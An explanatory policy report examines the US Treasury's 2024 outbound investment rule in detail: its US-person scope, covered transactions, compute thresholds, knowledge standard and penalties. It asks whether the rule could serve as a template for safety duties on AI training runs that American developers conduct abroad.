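# The US outbound investment rule as a model for safety duties on AI training abroad

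## Why rules on AI training can be avoided abroad, and where the outbound investment rule came from

The US outbound investment rule is a set of Treasury Department regulations that limits American investment in Chinese technology companies. It took effect on January 2, 2025. It bans some investments in companies that work on artificial intelligence, advanced chips or quantum technology, and requires investors to report others. Its legal citation is 31 CFR Part 850, and it can be called "the 2024 rule" for short, after the year Treasury published it.

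The duties in the 2024 rule apply to every "US person", wherever they are in the world. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone in the United States. An American venture capitalist therefore has the same duties whether she signs a deal in Singapore or Boston. An AI safety law could in principle work the same way, requiring an American developer to take the same precautions when training a model in Abu Dhabi as in Texas.

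### Training runs and how to measure them

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. At the start they are close to random, so the model is useless. During training, computers give the model a batch of text, measure how badly it predicted that text, and adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this for weeks, using thousands of chips working together. The term "training run" covers all of this computation, as well as later computation that substantially changes an existing model.

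The usual measure of a run's size is the number of operations it takes, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For an ordinary language model there is a handy rule of thumb: about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out the correction. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs

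6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

The same number can also be calculated from the hardware. If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10^19 per second and reach 10^26 in about 29 days. Several AI laws use a count like this as a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a legal duty applies.

Nothing in this arithmetic depends on where the chips are. That is convenient for measurement and awkward for the law.

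### How a developer escapes a duty tied to place

Suppose a US law requires a safety case before any training run above 10^26 operations begins in an American data center. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Writing a good one might take months. A developer who doesn't want to wait can rent a cluster in Malaysia, send over the code and data, and start the run from San Francisco. When the run ends, the developer copies the parameters home. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The law doesn't require a safety case for this run because it took place outside the United States.

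Proposals for regulating AI often cover only training within a country's territory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes domestic regimes that require risk assessments and government approval before the largest training runs, along with audits of data centers. The stated aim is to assure a government that companies are not carrying out unsafe or secret runs "within its territory", so the assurance does not extend to runs abroad.

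Training is also easier to move than most of what AI companies do. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) contrasts it with inference, the computation that answers users' queries. Inference works better close to users, because they notice delay. Users don't wait for responses from a training run, so its location matters far less.

Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest language models in south-east Asian data centers, where they can use Nvidia chips that US export controls keep out of China, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). This is good evidence that large developers can move their training when a rule gets in the way, but weaker evidence that they would move it to avoid safety rules. Alibaba and ByteDance went abroad for chips they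 could not get at home, which doesn't show that an American company would go abroad to skip a safety case.

A safety duty that depends on where training happens also lapses when a developer goes abroad for ordinary commercial reasons, such as electricity in the Gulf, even if it isn't trying to avoid the duty. Brookings lists such reasons: in parts of the United States a grid connection takes years, some counties have stopped approving data centers, and other governments offer cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies.

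The best reason to doubt that any of this is urgent comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Its *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could stop a leading AI company from emigrating by blocking exports of its chips and freezing its transactions. It adds that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of computing to such companies, have almost all their AI data centers in the United States. Both points seem right, and the second limits how much training could move abroad in the near term. But the argument is about a company that moves its headquarters, staff and money out of reach. Renting a foreign cluster for a month is a much smaller step, and the company stays American throughout, so a rule modeled on the outbound program could still apply to it.

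Moving to escape stricter rules is called regulatory arbitrage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts it among the problems that are harder to solve without strong coordination between countries. The article *AI regulation* describes it as a game in which a government regulates conduct within its borders, companies either comply or try to evade the rules, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or switches to rules that reach across borders. Those cross-border rules need a basis other than the data center's location.

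### Place, person, market and chips

A law can apply to an activity because of where it happens, who does it, which market its product reaches, or what equipment it requires.

By default, a government's rules apply within its own territory. A county moratorium on new data centers, for example, doesn't stop construction a mile outside the county. Lawyers call this the territorial principle. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the principle covers conduct within a state's territory and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. So a government might claim authority over a foreign training run because the resulting model could do harm at home. But it would have to show those effects, which is hard to do before the model exists.

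The 2024 rule applies according to who is acting rather than where they act. Under international law's nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Data-access law is a simple example. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both require their companies to hand over data on a lawful request, wherever the companies store it.

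For AI training, the US person could be the developer or the company that runs the data center. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 18% of them. Weighted by investment, the study's rough stand-in for computing capacity, the US share is 48%, or 56% among projects reported to involve AI. The estimate is crude because the data end in 2024, they mix existing with planned projects, and more than a third of the total value has no identified operator. Even so, an American developer that rents capacity abroad has a fair chance of renting it from another American company, which would give the US government two US persons to hold responsible for the same training run.

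Legal authority over a company does not give a government control of a data center abroad, though. The host country also has a claim on the data center, and Richardson and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. A company can also try to put the project under a different legal person, such as a foreign subsidiary, and the drafters of the 2024 rule wrote provisions against this.

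European AI law gets much of its reach from the European market. Recital 22 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), extends the law to providers established outside the EU if they intend their systems' output to be used in the EU, partly to prevent circumvention. California's SB 942 similarly covers AI systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have over a million monthly users. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that California's AI laws depend on where users are, not where a company is registered.

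This works well for products, because a developer that wants European customers must meet European rules wherever it trains. It works less well for a model that nobody sells. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate inference, observes that domestic rules of this kind bind foreign providers only when they sell into the territory or operate there. Sale also comes after training is over, and US lawmakers are increasingly interested in what happens earlier. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government's AI testing center, CAISI, set limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for speed limits to keep AI systems from fully taking over their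 own improvement. Such duties apply while a model is still under development, when it may have no customers anywhere.

The remaining option is to control the chips. US export controls kept Nvidia's best processors out of China, but Alibaba and ByteDance moved their training to countries where the chips were available. Export controls also do little about chips already lawfully exported to friendly countries, which is where an American developer would look for a cluster to rent. Another approach is to keep chips in the United States. The Biden administration issued a rule, since rescinded, that according to Redwood Research required companies to keep at least half their computing capacity there.

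### From Executive Order 14105 to the final rule

The US government adopted the person-based approach out of concern about China. It already reviewed foreign investment coming into the country and controlled exports of sensitive goods, but neither tool covered an American investor who shipped no goods but helped a Chinese chip designer grow. An early effort to fill this gap failed. *Much Ado About Outbound*, a guide to the rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn, says this failure built support for action by the president. The Senate's explanation of the 2023 spending bill then gave Treasury 60 days to report on what an outbound investment program would need.

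On August 9, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Biden, 2023). In it he declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreign parties in response to a threat from abroad. He identified the threat as the progress of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities. An annex named only China, together with Hong Kong and Macau. The order required Treasury to write regulations that would ban the most dangerous investments and require reports on others. The 2024 rule still uses the order's definition of a US person.

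Treasury wanted to restrict American investment, even though money is available from many other places, because American investors bring more than money. U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), the advance notice issued on the same day as the order, lists the "intangible benefits" that often come with a US investment: standing and prominence, help with management, introductions to other investors and to skilled staff, access to markets, and easier financing later on. For example, when a well-known California fund backs a Shenzhen start-up, it signals to others that the start-up is worth backing, and a partner at the fund may spend years advising the founders.

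Advice and contacts travel with the people who have them, so a rule that covered only deals signed on US soil would have missed the help that US persons give from abroad. The advance notice therefore said that Treasury expected the regulations to apply to US persons "wherever they are located". Treasury also planned from the start to exempt certain purchases of publicly traded shares, because someone who buys a few shares on an exchange supplies money and very little else.

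Under the advance notice, the parties would also have to determine for themselves whether a deal was banned, reportable or neither. Treasury did not intend to review deals one by one. Requiring developers to submit a safety case for approval before a training run would depart from this design, because it is closer to the case-by-case review that Treasury declined to set up.

Treasury received sixty comment letters, many of them from business associations. They mostly asked for clearer definitions, consistency with other federal programs and a narrow scope that would not hurt American competitiveness. On June 21, 2024, Treasury issued a full proposed rule of the same title (U.S. Treasury, 2024), in which it confirmed that there would be no licensing process. The proposed rule included numbered examples, after commenters had asked for help applying the terms, and covered six kinds of deals,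 up from four.

The draft drew over 40 more letters. One commenter endorsed cutting companies that threaten national security off from all US investors and capital markets, while others wanted a rule no more burdensome than its purpose required. Treasury released the final rule on October 28, 2024, and published it on November 15 under the same title as the draft (U.S. Treasury, 2024). The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), requires US persons to report some deals, stay out of others, and take reasonable steps to keep the foreign companies they control out of the prohibited deals.

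Going from executive order to a rule in force took less than 17 months. That is quick for a new regulatory program, largely because the emergency law let Treasury act without waiting for Congress. However, a president can use that law only against a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Chinese military technology easily fits that description, but it is much harder to apply to an American company training its own model in a rented data center in Norway.

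### Earlier proposals to borrow from the rule

No known published proposal uses the outbound rule as a model for AI safety duties. The closest is Redwood Research's argument about companies leaving the country. Redwood Research cites presidents' past use of emergency powers to restrict US investment in chips abroad as evidence that the government could block a departure, but does not discuss what duties an American company should have for a training run it conducts overseas. Richardson and colleagues want governments to use the nationality of data center operators to regulate AI abroad. Their proposal relies on the same legal principle as the investment rule, but it puts the burden on the operator and does not draw on the rule itself. The adapted rule, meaning a hypothetical version of the 2024 rule that puts safety duties on US persons' training runs abroad, therefore has no known earlier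 draft, and its terms have to come from the text of Part 850.

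## What the 2024 rule requires of US persons

Treasury does not review deals in advance under the 2024 rule, so investors have to judge their own. Treasury also publishes no list of the companies the rule targets, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). An investor's lawyer has to work out whether anyone making the deal is a US person, whether the company on the other side is a "covered foreign person" (roughly, a Chinese company doing listed work in AI, chips or quantum technology), and whether the deal falls into one of six categories. If so, the lawyer then checks whether the rule bans the deal or only requires a report.

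These questions still apply to new deals, although Treasury published a draft replacement in October 2026. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) quotes Treasury's instruction to investors to keep complying with the current rule until it issues new regulations. The draft, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), would keep the current rule in force for deals made while that rule was in effect.

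### The two sides of a deal

Under § 850.229, an American company's branch office in Shanghai is a US person, but its Shanghai subsidiary is not, because the subsidiary is a separate company under Chinese law. The American parent still has duties concerning the subsidiary.

An individual counts as a US person while in the United States, even on a short visit. A Korean executive who spends a week in New York is a US person for that week, and she can break the rule by approving a prohibited deal while she is there. Her trip does not make her employer in Seoul a US person.

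Section 850.209 gives two ways for the other party to a deal to be a covered foreign person. In the usual one, the company must be a "person of a country of concern" and must engage in one of the listed activities. For simplicity, this paragraph calls a company that meets the first condition Chinese. A company is Chinese in this sense if it has its headquarters, legal registration or main place of management in China, if the Chinese government controls it, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of its votes, board power or equity. The Treasury Department gives the example of a company based elsewhere whose ten directors include six Chinese citizens with no US citizenship or residence. Those six hold 60% of the board's votes, so the company counts as Chinese under the rule.

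The company must also do the listed work itself. Buying an advanced chip does not count as designing one, and a Chinese company that does no listed work is not a covered foreign person merely because a chip designer owns it. Developing an AI system includes substantially changing someone else's model, and the Treasury Department gives removing a model's safeguards as an example. A company that adapts an outside model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use generally falls outside the definition.

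The other way to qualify is financial dependence, and it can apply to a company anywhere in the world. Suppose a Singapore company holds shares, votes, a board seat or contractual control in one or more Chinese companies that do listed work. The Singapore company is itself a covered foreign person if more than 50% of any one of these annual figures comes from them:

- its revenue
- its net income
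- its capital expenditure
- its operating expenses

The investor adds up the contributions of all the Chinese companies that account for at least $50,000 each. If two of them account for 30% and 21% of the Singapore company's net income, the total is 51% and the Singapore company qualifies, even if it owns only a tenth of each. It does not qualify if one accounts for 30% of its capital expenditure and the other for 21% of its net income, because the investor can't add percentages of different financial measures.

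### The six kinds of deal

Section 850.210 lists the covered transactions:

1. Buying shares in a covered foreign person, or a financial interest that can turn into shares, such as a convertible loan.
2. Lending to a covered foreign person on terms that resemble ownership, such as a share of the profits or the right to appoint directors.
3. Converting an interest acquired since January 2, 2025 into shares. A single convertible loan can therefore require two reports, one when the investor makes it and another when it converts.
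4. Buying, leasing or developing land, facilities or other assets in China, when the US person knows or plans that this will create a covered foreign person or lead a Chinese person to do listed work.
5. Entering a joint venture with a Chinese person, anywhere in the world, that will do listed work or plans to.
6. Buying a limited partner's stake in a foreign investment fund that will probably invest in Chinese chip, quantum or AI companies, if the fund then makes a deal that the rule would cover. (A limited partner supplies money and leaves the management to others.)

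All six depend on what the US person knew, which can include facts that a careful inquiry would have turned up.

A US person can't avoid the rule by investing through an intermediary. If a US person buys shares in a shell company created to acquire a stake in a Chinese chip designer, the rule treats the acquisition as that person's own. An ordinary investment in a multinational that owns such a designer is usually not covered. It becomes a covered transaction if, for example, the multinational says in its prospectus that it is raising money for that subsidiary, or if the multinational meets one of the 50% tests.

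Licensing, consulting and procurement contracts are not covered transactions unless someone uses them to evade the rule. This is a little odd for a program aimed partly at advice and contacts. The rule doesn't cover a consultant who sells a Chinese AI company only advice, though export controls or other laws may restrict what the consultant can share.

### Banned or reportable

Whether a covered transaction is banned depends on what the foreign company does, not on the size of the stake. Prohibited transactions, defined in section 850.224, include deals with companies that make chip-design software or advanced chipmaking equipment, design or manufacture the most advanced chips, or develop quantum computers. US persons may make notifiable transactions, defined in section 850.217, but must report them. These include deals with companies that make less advanced chips.

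For AI, the rule's requirements depend on a system's purpose and the computation used to train it. The rule bans a deal if the company develops a system that it intends for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or one designed exclusively for such use. It also bans the deal if training took more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for a system trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Investors must notify Treasury of a deal that isn't banned if the company develops a system designed partly for military or surveillance use, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots, or if training took more than 10^23 operations. An American can invest in the developer of a small recipe-recommendation model without notifying Treasury, because the model meets none of these tests.

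A notifiable transaction becomes prohibited if the foreign company is on certain US government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. An investor therefore still has to check these lists after finding that a deal is only notifiable.

### Foreign subsidiaries and American executives abroad

The duties described so far cover a US person's own deals. If the rule imposed only those duties, an American company could have its Dutch subsidiary buy the stake, or an American executive could approve the purchase at a foreign fund. The rule has three provisions for such cases.

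Section 850.302 requires a US person to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent its controlled foreign entities from making deals that would be banned for a US person. A foreign entity is controlled if the US person is its parent, meaning that the US person holds more than half of its votes or of its board's voting power, is its general partner or managing member, or, if the entity is an investment fund, is its investment adviser.

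Section 850.206 gives the method for counting votes held through several layers of companies. If an American company holds 60% of a Dutch company, which holds 51% of a company in Singapore, the American company is the Dutch company's parent. The rule therefore credits it with the whole 51% of the Singapore votes, rather than the 30.6% that multiplying the percentages would give, and the Singapore company is a controlled foreign entity. If the American company held only 50% of the Dutch company, it would not be a parent on that basis and would multiply the percentages. If the Dutch company held 80% of the Singapore votes, the American share would then be 0.5 × 80% = 40%. A further 15% held directly would bring that share to 55% and make the Singapore company a controlled foreign entity.

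If a controlled foreign entity makes a banned deal, its American parent has not automatically broken the rule. Treasury looks at what the parent did to prevent it and names five factors:

- whether the two companies signed agreements about complying with the rule
- whether the parent had governance or shareholder rights over the entity, and used them
- whether both carried out regular training and internal reporting
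- whether they had documented internal controls and reviewed them periodically
- whether they tested or audited those controls

The Treasury Department says it will also consider whether the parent acted in good faith and gave its compliance staff enough resources and authority to be effective. Adopting the measures above therefore does not guarantee compliance, and written policies that nobody reads would presumably count for little.

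The reporting duty is stricter. Under § 850.402, a US person must report any deal by its controlled foreign entity that would be notifiable if a US person made it, and can't satisfy this duty by showing that it tried to comply.

Section 850.303 bars a US person, whether an individual or a company, from "knowingly directing" a deal by a non-US person that the US person knows would be banned if a US person made it. The US person must have authority to make decisions for the foreign business, or to take a substantial part in them, and must use it to order or approve the deal. Officers and directors have such authority, and the rule applies whether or not the US person owns the business. An American officer who votes on a foreign company's investment committee to buy into a Chinese quantum computer developer breaks the rule, even if the other members would have approved the purchase anyway. An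 American accountant at the same company who checks the developer's finances on management's instructions does not break the rule.

The officer can avoid liability by recusal, which means taking no part in deciding on or recommending the deal, drafting or signing its documents, or negotiating with the Chinese company. According to the Treasury Department, an American who learns partway through negotiations that the deal would be banned is normally not liable if he withdraws at once. The foreign company may then complete the deal without him, so § 850.303 removes American judgment and contacts from a deal but does not necessarily stop it.

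Section 850.303 does not apply to notifiable transactions, so an American director of an independent foreign fund can approve one without reporting it. The COINS Act, the December 2025 statute behind the program, extends the provision to notifiable transactions once new regulations take effect, as Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for U.S. Outbound Investment Regime* (2026) explains.

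### Exceptions and exemptions

Most of the exceptions in § 850.501 are for investors who supply money but have little say in the company. They cover publicly traded shares, mutual funds and similar funds registered with US regulators, and derivatives that carry no right to equity. A limited partner's investment in a fund is also excepted if it is $2 million or less, or if the fund has promised in a binding contract not to use the money for deals the rule covers.

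An investor loses these exceptions if it gets rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. Those protections include the power to block a sale of nearly all the company's assets and the right to buy new shares to avoid dilution. Cleary Gottlieb reports that Treasury clarified in December 2025 that a passive investor may have the right to nominate a director but not to appoint one.

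The rule has other exceptions. An American may buy out all the Chinese owners of a company, provided the company is no longer a covered foreign person afterwards. Employees may accept shares as pay. An investor may provide money that a fund calls for later under a binding commitment made before January 2, 2025. The Treasury secretary can also exempt certain deals involving countries that have adequate controls of their own.

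The exception for deals within a corporate group covers only transactions between a US person and its controlled foreign entity that support work outside the listed activities, or that maintain listed work the entity was already doing before January 2, 2025. An American manufacturer can therefore put more money into its Chinese subsidiary's old chip-packaging line, or help it start making furniture, but it can't use this exception to pay for a new line of surveillance AI.

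For a covered transaction that fits no exception, § 850.502 allows the Treasury secretary to grant a national interest exemption. The applicant must explain how the deal would affect the country, and the secretary can consider factors such as supply chains, defense production and American technological leadership. Any exemption must be in writing and can carry binding conditions. The Treasury Department expects to grant one only in exceptional circumstances. Under the rule, an official decides on an individual deal in advance only when the investor requests this exemption.

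### Reports, records and penalties

A US person must file a notice with Treasury within 30 days after a notifiable transaction is complete. The 30 days start on the earliest date when any share, asset or right passes to the investor. The notice informs Treasury of the deal but does not let it block the deal beforehand.

In the notice, the investor must explain the commercial reason for the deal and why the rule covers it, state the deal's value, and give the total equity, votes and board seats that it will hold. It must also identify the Chinese company's owners, officers and directors, describe the company's listed activities and the known uses and users of its technology, and supply organizational charts. If the investor can't get a piece of information, it must say why and describe its efforts to get it.

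The chief executive or another authorized officer signs a certification that the notice is accurate and complete to the best of the filer's knowledge. Knowingly and willfully lying in it is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The investor must keep a copy for ten years, along with supporting documents such as pitch decks, contracts and its research into the company. Treasury may send nothing in response except an acknowledgment.

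If a US person acquires actual knowledge after a deal that it would have been covered had the investor known the facts at the time, the investor has 30 days to report it to Treasury, whether the deal would have been notifiable or prohibited. The report does not protect the investor if Treasury concludes that the investor knew, or should have known, those facts from the start.

The U.S. Treasury estimated in the final rule that 180 investors a year would file 318 notices, each taking 50 to 90 hours. It predicted that this would cost them a total of $3.5 million to $8.3 million a year, or about $11,000 to $26,000 per notice. One commenter on the draft thought the real impact would be at least ten times Treasury's earlier estimate, but gave no data to support this.

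The maximum civil penalty is large by comparison, at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Treasury Department's *Notice on Penalty Inflation Adjustments for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the dollar figure, which normally rises every January. It did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented the collection of the October 2025 inflation data that the formula needs. The White House budget director told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026). Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) includes Treasury's penalties among those affected.

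Willful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Treasury can also cancel a prohibited transaction or force the investor to sell its stake. If an investor voluntarily discloses a violation, Treasury will take this into account, but a notice that the rule already required doesn't earn the same credit.

### One purchase from start to finish

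In a hypothetical case, a venture capital fund organized in Delaware and run from Boston pays $30 million for 10% of a private company in Hangzhou. The company has trained a language model with 3 × 10^24 operations and sells it to banks for customer service.

The fund is a US person because it is organized under US law. The Hangzhou company is a covered foreign person because it is Chinese and has developed an AI system using more than 10^23 operations. Before signing, the fund asks how much computation the model took and what customers use it for, and it gets written assurances about both, so it can't claim afterwards that it didn't know.

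Buying shares is a covered transaction, and no exception helps. The company's stock doesn't trade publicly, and the $2 million limit is for limited partners in funds. The model took less than 10^25 operations, has no military or surveillance purpose, and its developer is on no blacklist. The purchase is therefore notifiable, and the fund may go ahead. (Under the October 2026 proposal it could not. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes a ban on investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system.)

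If the fund acquires the shares on March 2, the notice is due by April 1. If the fund does not file it, the maximum civil penalty is $60 million, twice the price of the stake. Treasury could not force a sale over the missing notice alone, because it can force sales only for prohibited transactions.

If the company trains a larger model with 2 × 10^25 operations a year later, the fund can keep its shares and has no duty to monitor what the company does, but it can't buy more. If the company had said in its pitch that the $30 million would pay for that larger model, however, the fund would have known that the company was very likely to exceed the threshold, and the original purchase would have been illegal.

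A fund organized in the Cayman Islands would not be a US person, even with the same Boston managers, but the Boston firm that advises it is one, and the firm's role as investment adviser makes it the fund's parent. The firm would therefore have to report the purchase. If the company had already passed 10^25 training operations, the firm would have to take all reasonable steps to prevent the purchase, and an American partner who voted for it on the fund's investment committee would be knowingly directing a banned deal.

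### A developer's own training run

Suppose that an American AI company rents a data center in Norway for a month and trains a model with 10^27 operations. It is a US person, but the other three questions don't apply to what it is doing. The company is developing the model itself, so there is no covered foreign person. Renting computing capacity is a procurement contract, and the rule's category for leased assets applies only to assets in a country of concern. The training run uses 100 times the computation that would make an investment in a Chinese developer illegal, but that threshold applies to a Chinese company in which someone is investing, and there is no such company here.

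Using a Norwegian subsidiary would not change this. The rule would require the American parent to take reasonable steps to keep the subsidiary from making banned investments, but not to supervise what the subsidiary trains. An American executive who ordered the training run would also not be knowingly directing a transaction under § 850.303.

The rule would apply if the developer entered a joint venture with a Chinese partner to train the model, even if the training took place in Norway. It could also apply if the developer set up its own subsidiary in China to do the work, since that would create a Chinese company engaged in a listed activity. Without a Chinese company or partner, the developer does not have to tell Treasury about the run.

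## The knowledge standard and whom it would bind in a training rule

The 2024 rule covers a deal only if the investor knew the relevant facts at the time. But Treasury counts some facts as known even if the investor never learned them, because otherwise a fund could escape the rule by not investigating.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Section 850.216 gives three ways to know a fact:

- actual knowledge that the fact exists or is substantially certain to occur
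- awareness of a high probability that it exists or will occur
- reason to know that it exists

Suppose a fund invests in a Shenzhen company, and the deal is illegal because the company's model took more than 10^25 operations to train. If the company's engineers told the fund the number, the fund had actual knowledge. If the founder avoided the question but mentioned that the run kept 20,000 chips busy for two months, the fund was probably aware of a high probability that the model was over the threshold. At a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, those chips would have performed about 4 × 10^25 operations. If the fund never asked, and the number was in a technical report on the company's website, the fund had reason to know.

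The definition extends actual knowledge and awareness of a high probability to future events, but limits reason to know to facts that already exist. Under its guidance, however, when a company moves into listed work after a deal, Treasury considers whether the investor "had or should have had" an awareness that the change was likely. An investor who didn't read a business plan announcing the change therefore can't safely rely on the definition's narrower wording.

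### The reasonable and diligent inquiry

Under § 850.104, a US person is responsible for what it could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". The section lists seven factors that Treasury considers:

1. the questions the US person asked the target company or another party to the deal, such as a joint venture partner
2. the contractual promises about the relevant facts that it obtained or tried to obtain
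3. its efforts to obtain and consider available non-public information
4. the available public information, its efforts to obtain and consider it, and whether its other information was consistent with it
5. whether it purposefully avoided learning something
6. warning signs, such as evasive answers or a refusal to give information or promises
7. its use of available public and commercial databases to check what it was told

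The list is illustrative, and some factors won't matter to a particular deal. An investor that makes a reasonable inquiry and still doesn't learn the facts has not made a covered transaction, even if the company was already doing listed work.

An investor who wants to know how much computation a company used usually has to ask, because only the company has the records. The Treasury Department suggests getting a written warranty. A warranty does not guarantee protection, but it is evidence that the investor had no reason to know otherwise, if there were no warning signs or contrary information.

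The investor can also check the answer roughly. Suppose the company warrants that its model took 8 × 10^24 operations, but its technical report describes 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25,

which is well above the threshold for a ban. The company may have a good explanation, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. But an investor who read the report and didn't ask about the difference would have trouble claiming that its inquiry was diligent.

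The investor also has to ask what the model was built from. Treasury adds together the operations used to train every component of a combined system. If a company trains a model to imitate another model, Treasury counts the training of both. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations to imitate one trained with 9 × 10^24 therefore counts as 1.1 × 10^25. The total is hard to determine when the older model belongs to another company that has never published its figure, because even the target company may not know it. Treasury's guidance gives no method for that case.

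### What investors objected to

According to the U.S. Treasury, investors who commented on the 2024 draft said they could not verify much of what they would be expected to find out. They cited the difficulty of researching companies in China, the amount of public information in languages other than English, and the speed of venture capital deals. Several wanted a safe harbor, which would guarantee protection to investors who took certain steps, such as obtaining warranties or asking a standard set of questions.

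Treasury refused to set fixed steps, saying that deals vary too much. It instead added § 850.104(d), in which it promised to consider the totality of the circumstances. This helps an investor who met real obstacles, but it does not specify in advance when an investor can stop looking.

One commenter asked Treasury to consider only the information an investor already had. Treasury answered that this "could incentivize purposeful blindness". Another said a company's refusal to give warranties should not by itself be a warning sign. Treasury kept refusals among its examples of warning signs but said it would weigh them alongside everything else.

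Treasury did accept some of the commenters' points. It dropped references to the investor's legal counsel after a commenter objected that they could attribute a lawyer's knowledge to the client. It also clarified that investors generally need to research only the parties to the deal, although they may have to ask about a party's owners or subsidiaries to work out whether the rule covers it. Treasury added that investors don't have to review all public information, but should compare a company's answers with commercial databases, as they already do when checking for sanctions or bribery risks.

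### Learning the facts afterwards

Section 850.403 requires investors to report a deal within 30 days of learning facts that would have brought it under the rule. Only actual knowledge triggers this duty, not awareness of a high probability or reason to know. The Treasury Department explains that it did not want to make investors keep researching a company after a deal if they had made a reasonable inquiry beforehand.

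A 30-day deadline makes sense for a share purchase, which happens once, but it would work badly for training. As calculated earlier, 100,000 chips can reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If a cloud company learned on the third day that a customer's run lacked a required safety case, the deadline would let it wait until after the run had finished. A training rule would need a deadline of a few days.

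A training rule would also need to test knowledge more than once. A cloud company measures its customers' usage throughout a training run, so by the second week it may know much more than it did when it signed the contract.

### The October 2026 proposal

The knowledge standard will probably remain largely unchanged in the replacement rule. The Treasury Department says its October 2026 proposal keeps definitions and concepts from the current regulations where they are consistent with the COINS Act. The law firm Wiley, in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), also expects the general framework to stay. Treasury must issue the final rule by March 13, 2027.

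The facts that investors need to find out would change more. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reports that the proposal drops the compute thresholds for AI. An investor would then only need to know whether a Chinese company develops an AI system, which is much easier to find out than how many operations the company used to train it. But the proposal would also cover companies whose management a Chinese person can direct by contract or other means, and that control is harder to see from outside than a shareholding.

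### The developer

A developer knows how large its own training run is because it chose the chips, the data and the number of parameters. A knowledge standard therefore adds little to its duties, and a training rule could apply to any run above the threshold without one.

There are two cases in which a developer might not know whether its training will cross the threshold. In the first, a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations, finds that the model is still improving, and continues past 10^26. It did not know at the start that it would cross the threshold, though its budget or internal schedule might show that it expected to. The 2024 rule is a useful precedent because its category for assets in China covers results that the US person only plans, and Treasury looks for evidence of those plans in business plans and board presentations. In the second case, a developer trains a model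 to imitate someone else's and doesn't know how much computation the older model took.

### Companies one step away

The reason-to-know standard matters more for companies that contribute to a training run than for the company conducting it. These contributors matter most when the developer hides its identity or when the company conducting the run is not a US person.

The 2024 rule already requires US parents to take reasonable steps to control their foreign subsidiaries' investments. A parent has the right to see a subsidiary's accounts and usually approves its large expenses. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on the hardware assumed above, which would cost almost $140 million at $2 an hour. A parent could hardly miss an expense of that size. A reasonable inquiry would be to ask for the subsidiary's training plans before each budget and compare them with its computing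 bills. A parent that never asked would have reason to know about the run.

An American company might supply money or chips to a joint venture in which a foreign partner trains the models. Before signing, it could reasonably ask how large the planned runs are, where they will take place and who will write the safety case. It could also negotiate a right to advance notice of each run, since the venture may not train anything large until years later. If a rule considered only what the American partner knew at signing, as the 2024 rule does for investments, the partner would usually have known nothing about the run.

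A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but often not what the customer is computing. The number of chips and the rental period are enough to rule out most customers. Someone who rents 1,000 chips for a month can perform only about 10^24 operations, 1% of a 10^26 threshold, so the provider need not ask that customer anything. It could reasonably ask its few very large customers who they are, whether they are training a model, and how many operations they expect to use. It should not normally have to inspect their code or data. Some providers may have to ask similar questions anyway, because a November 2026 Commerce Department rule, described in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), covers certain foreign data center activities involving remote access to computing power.

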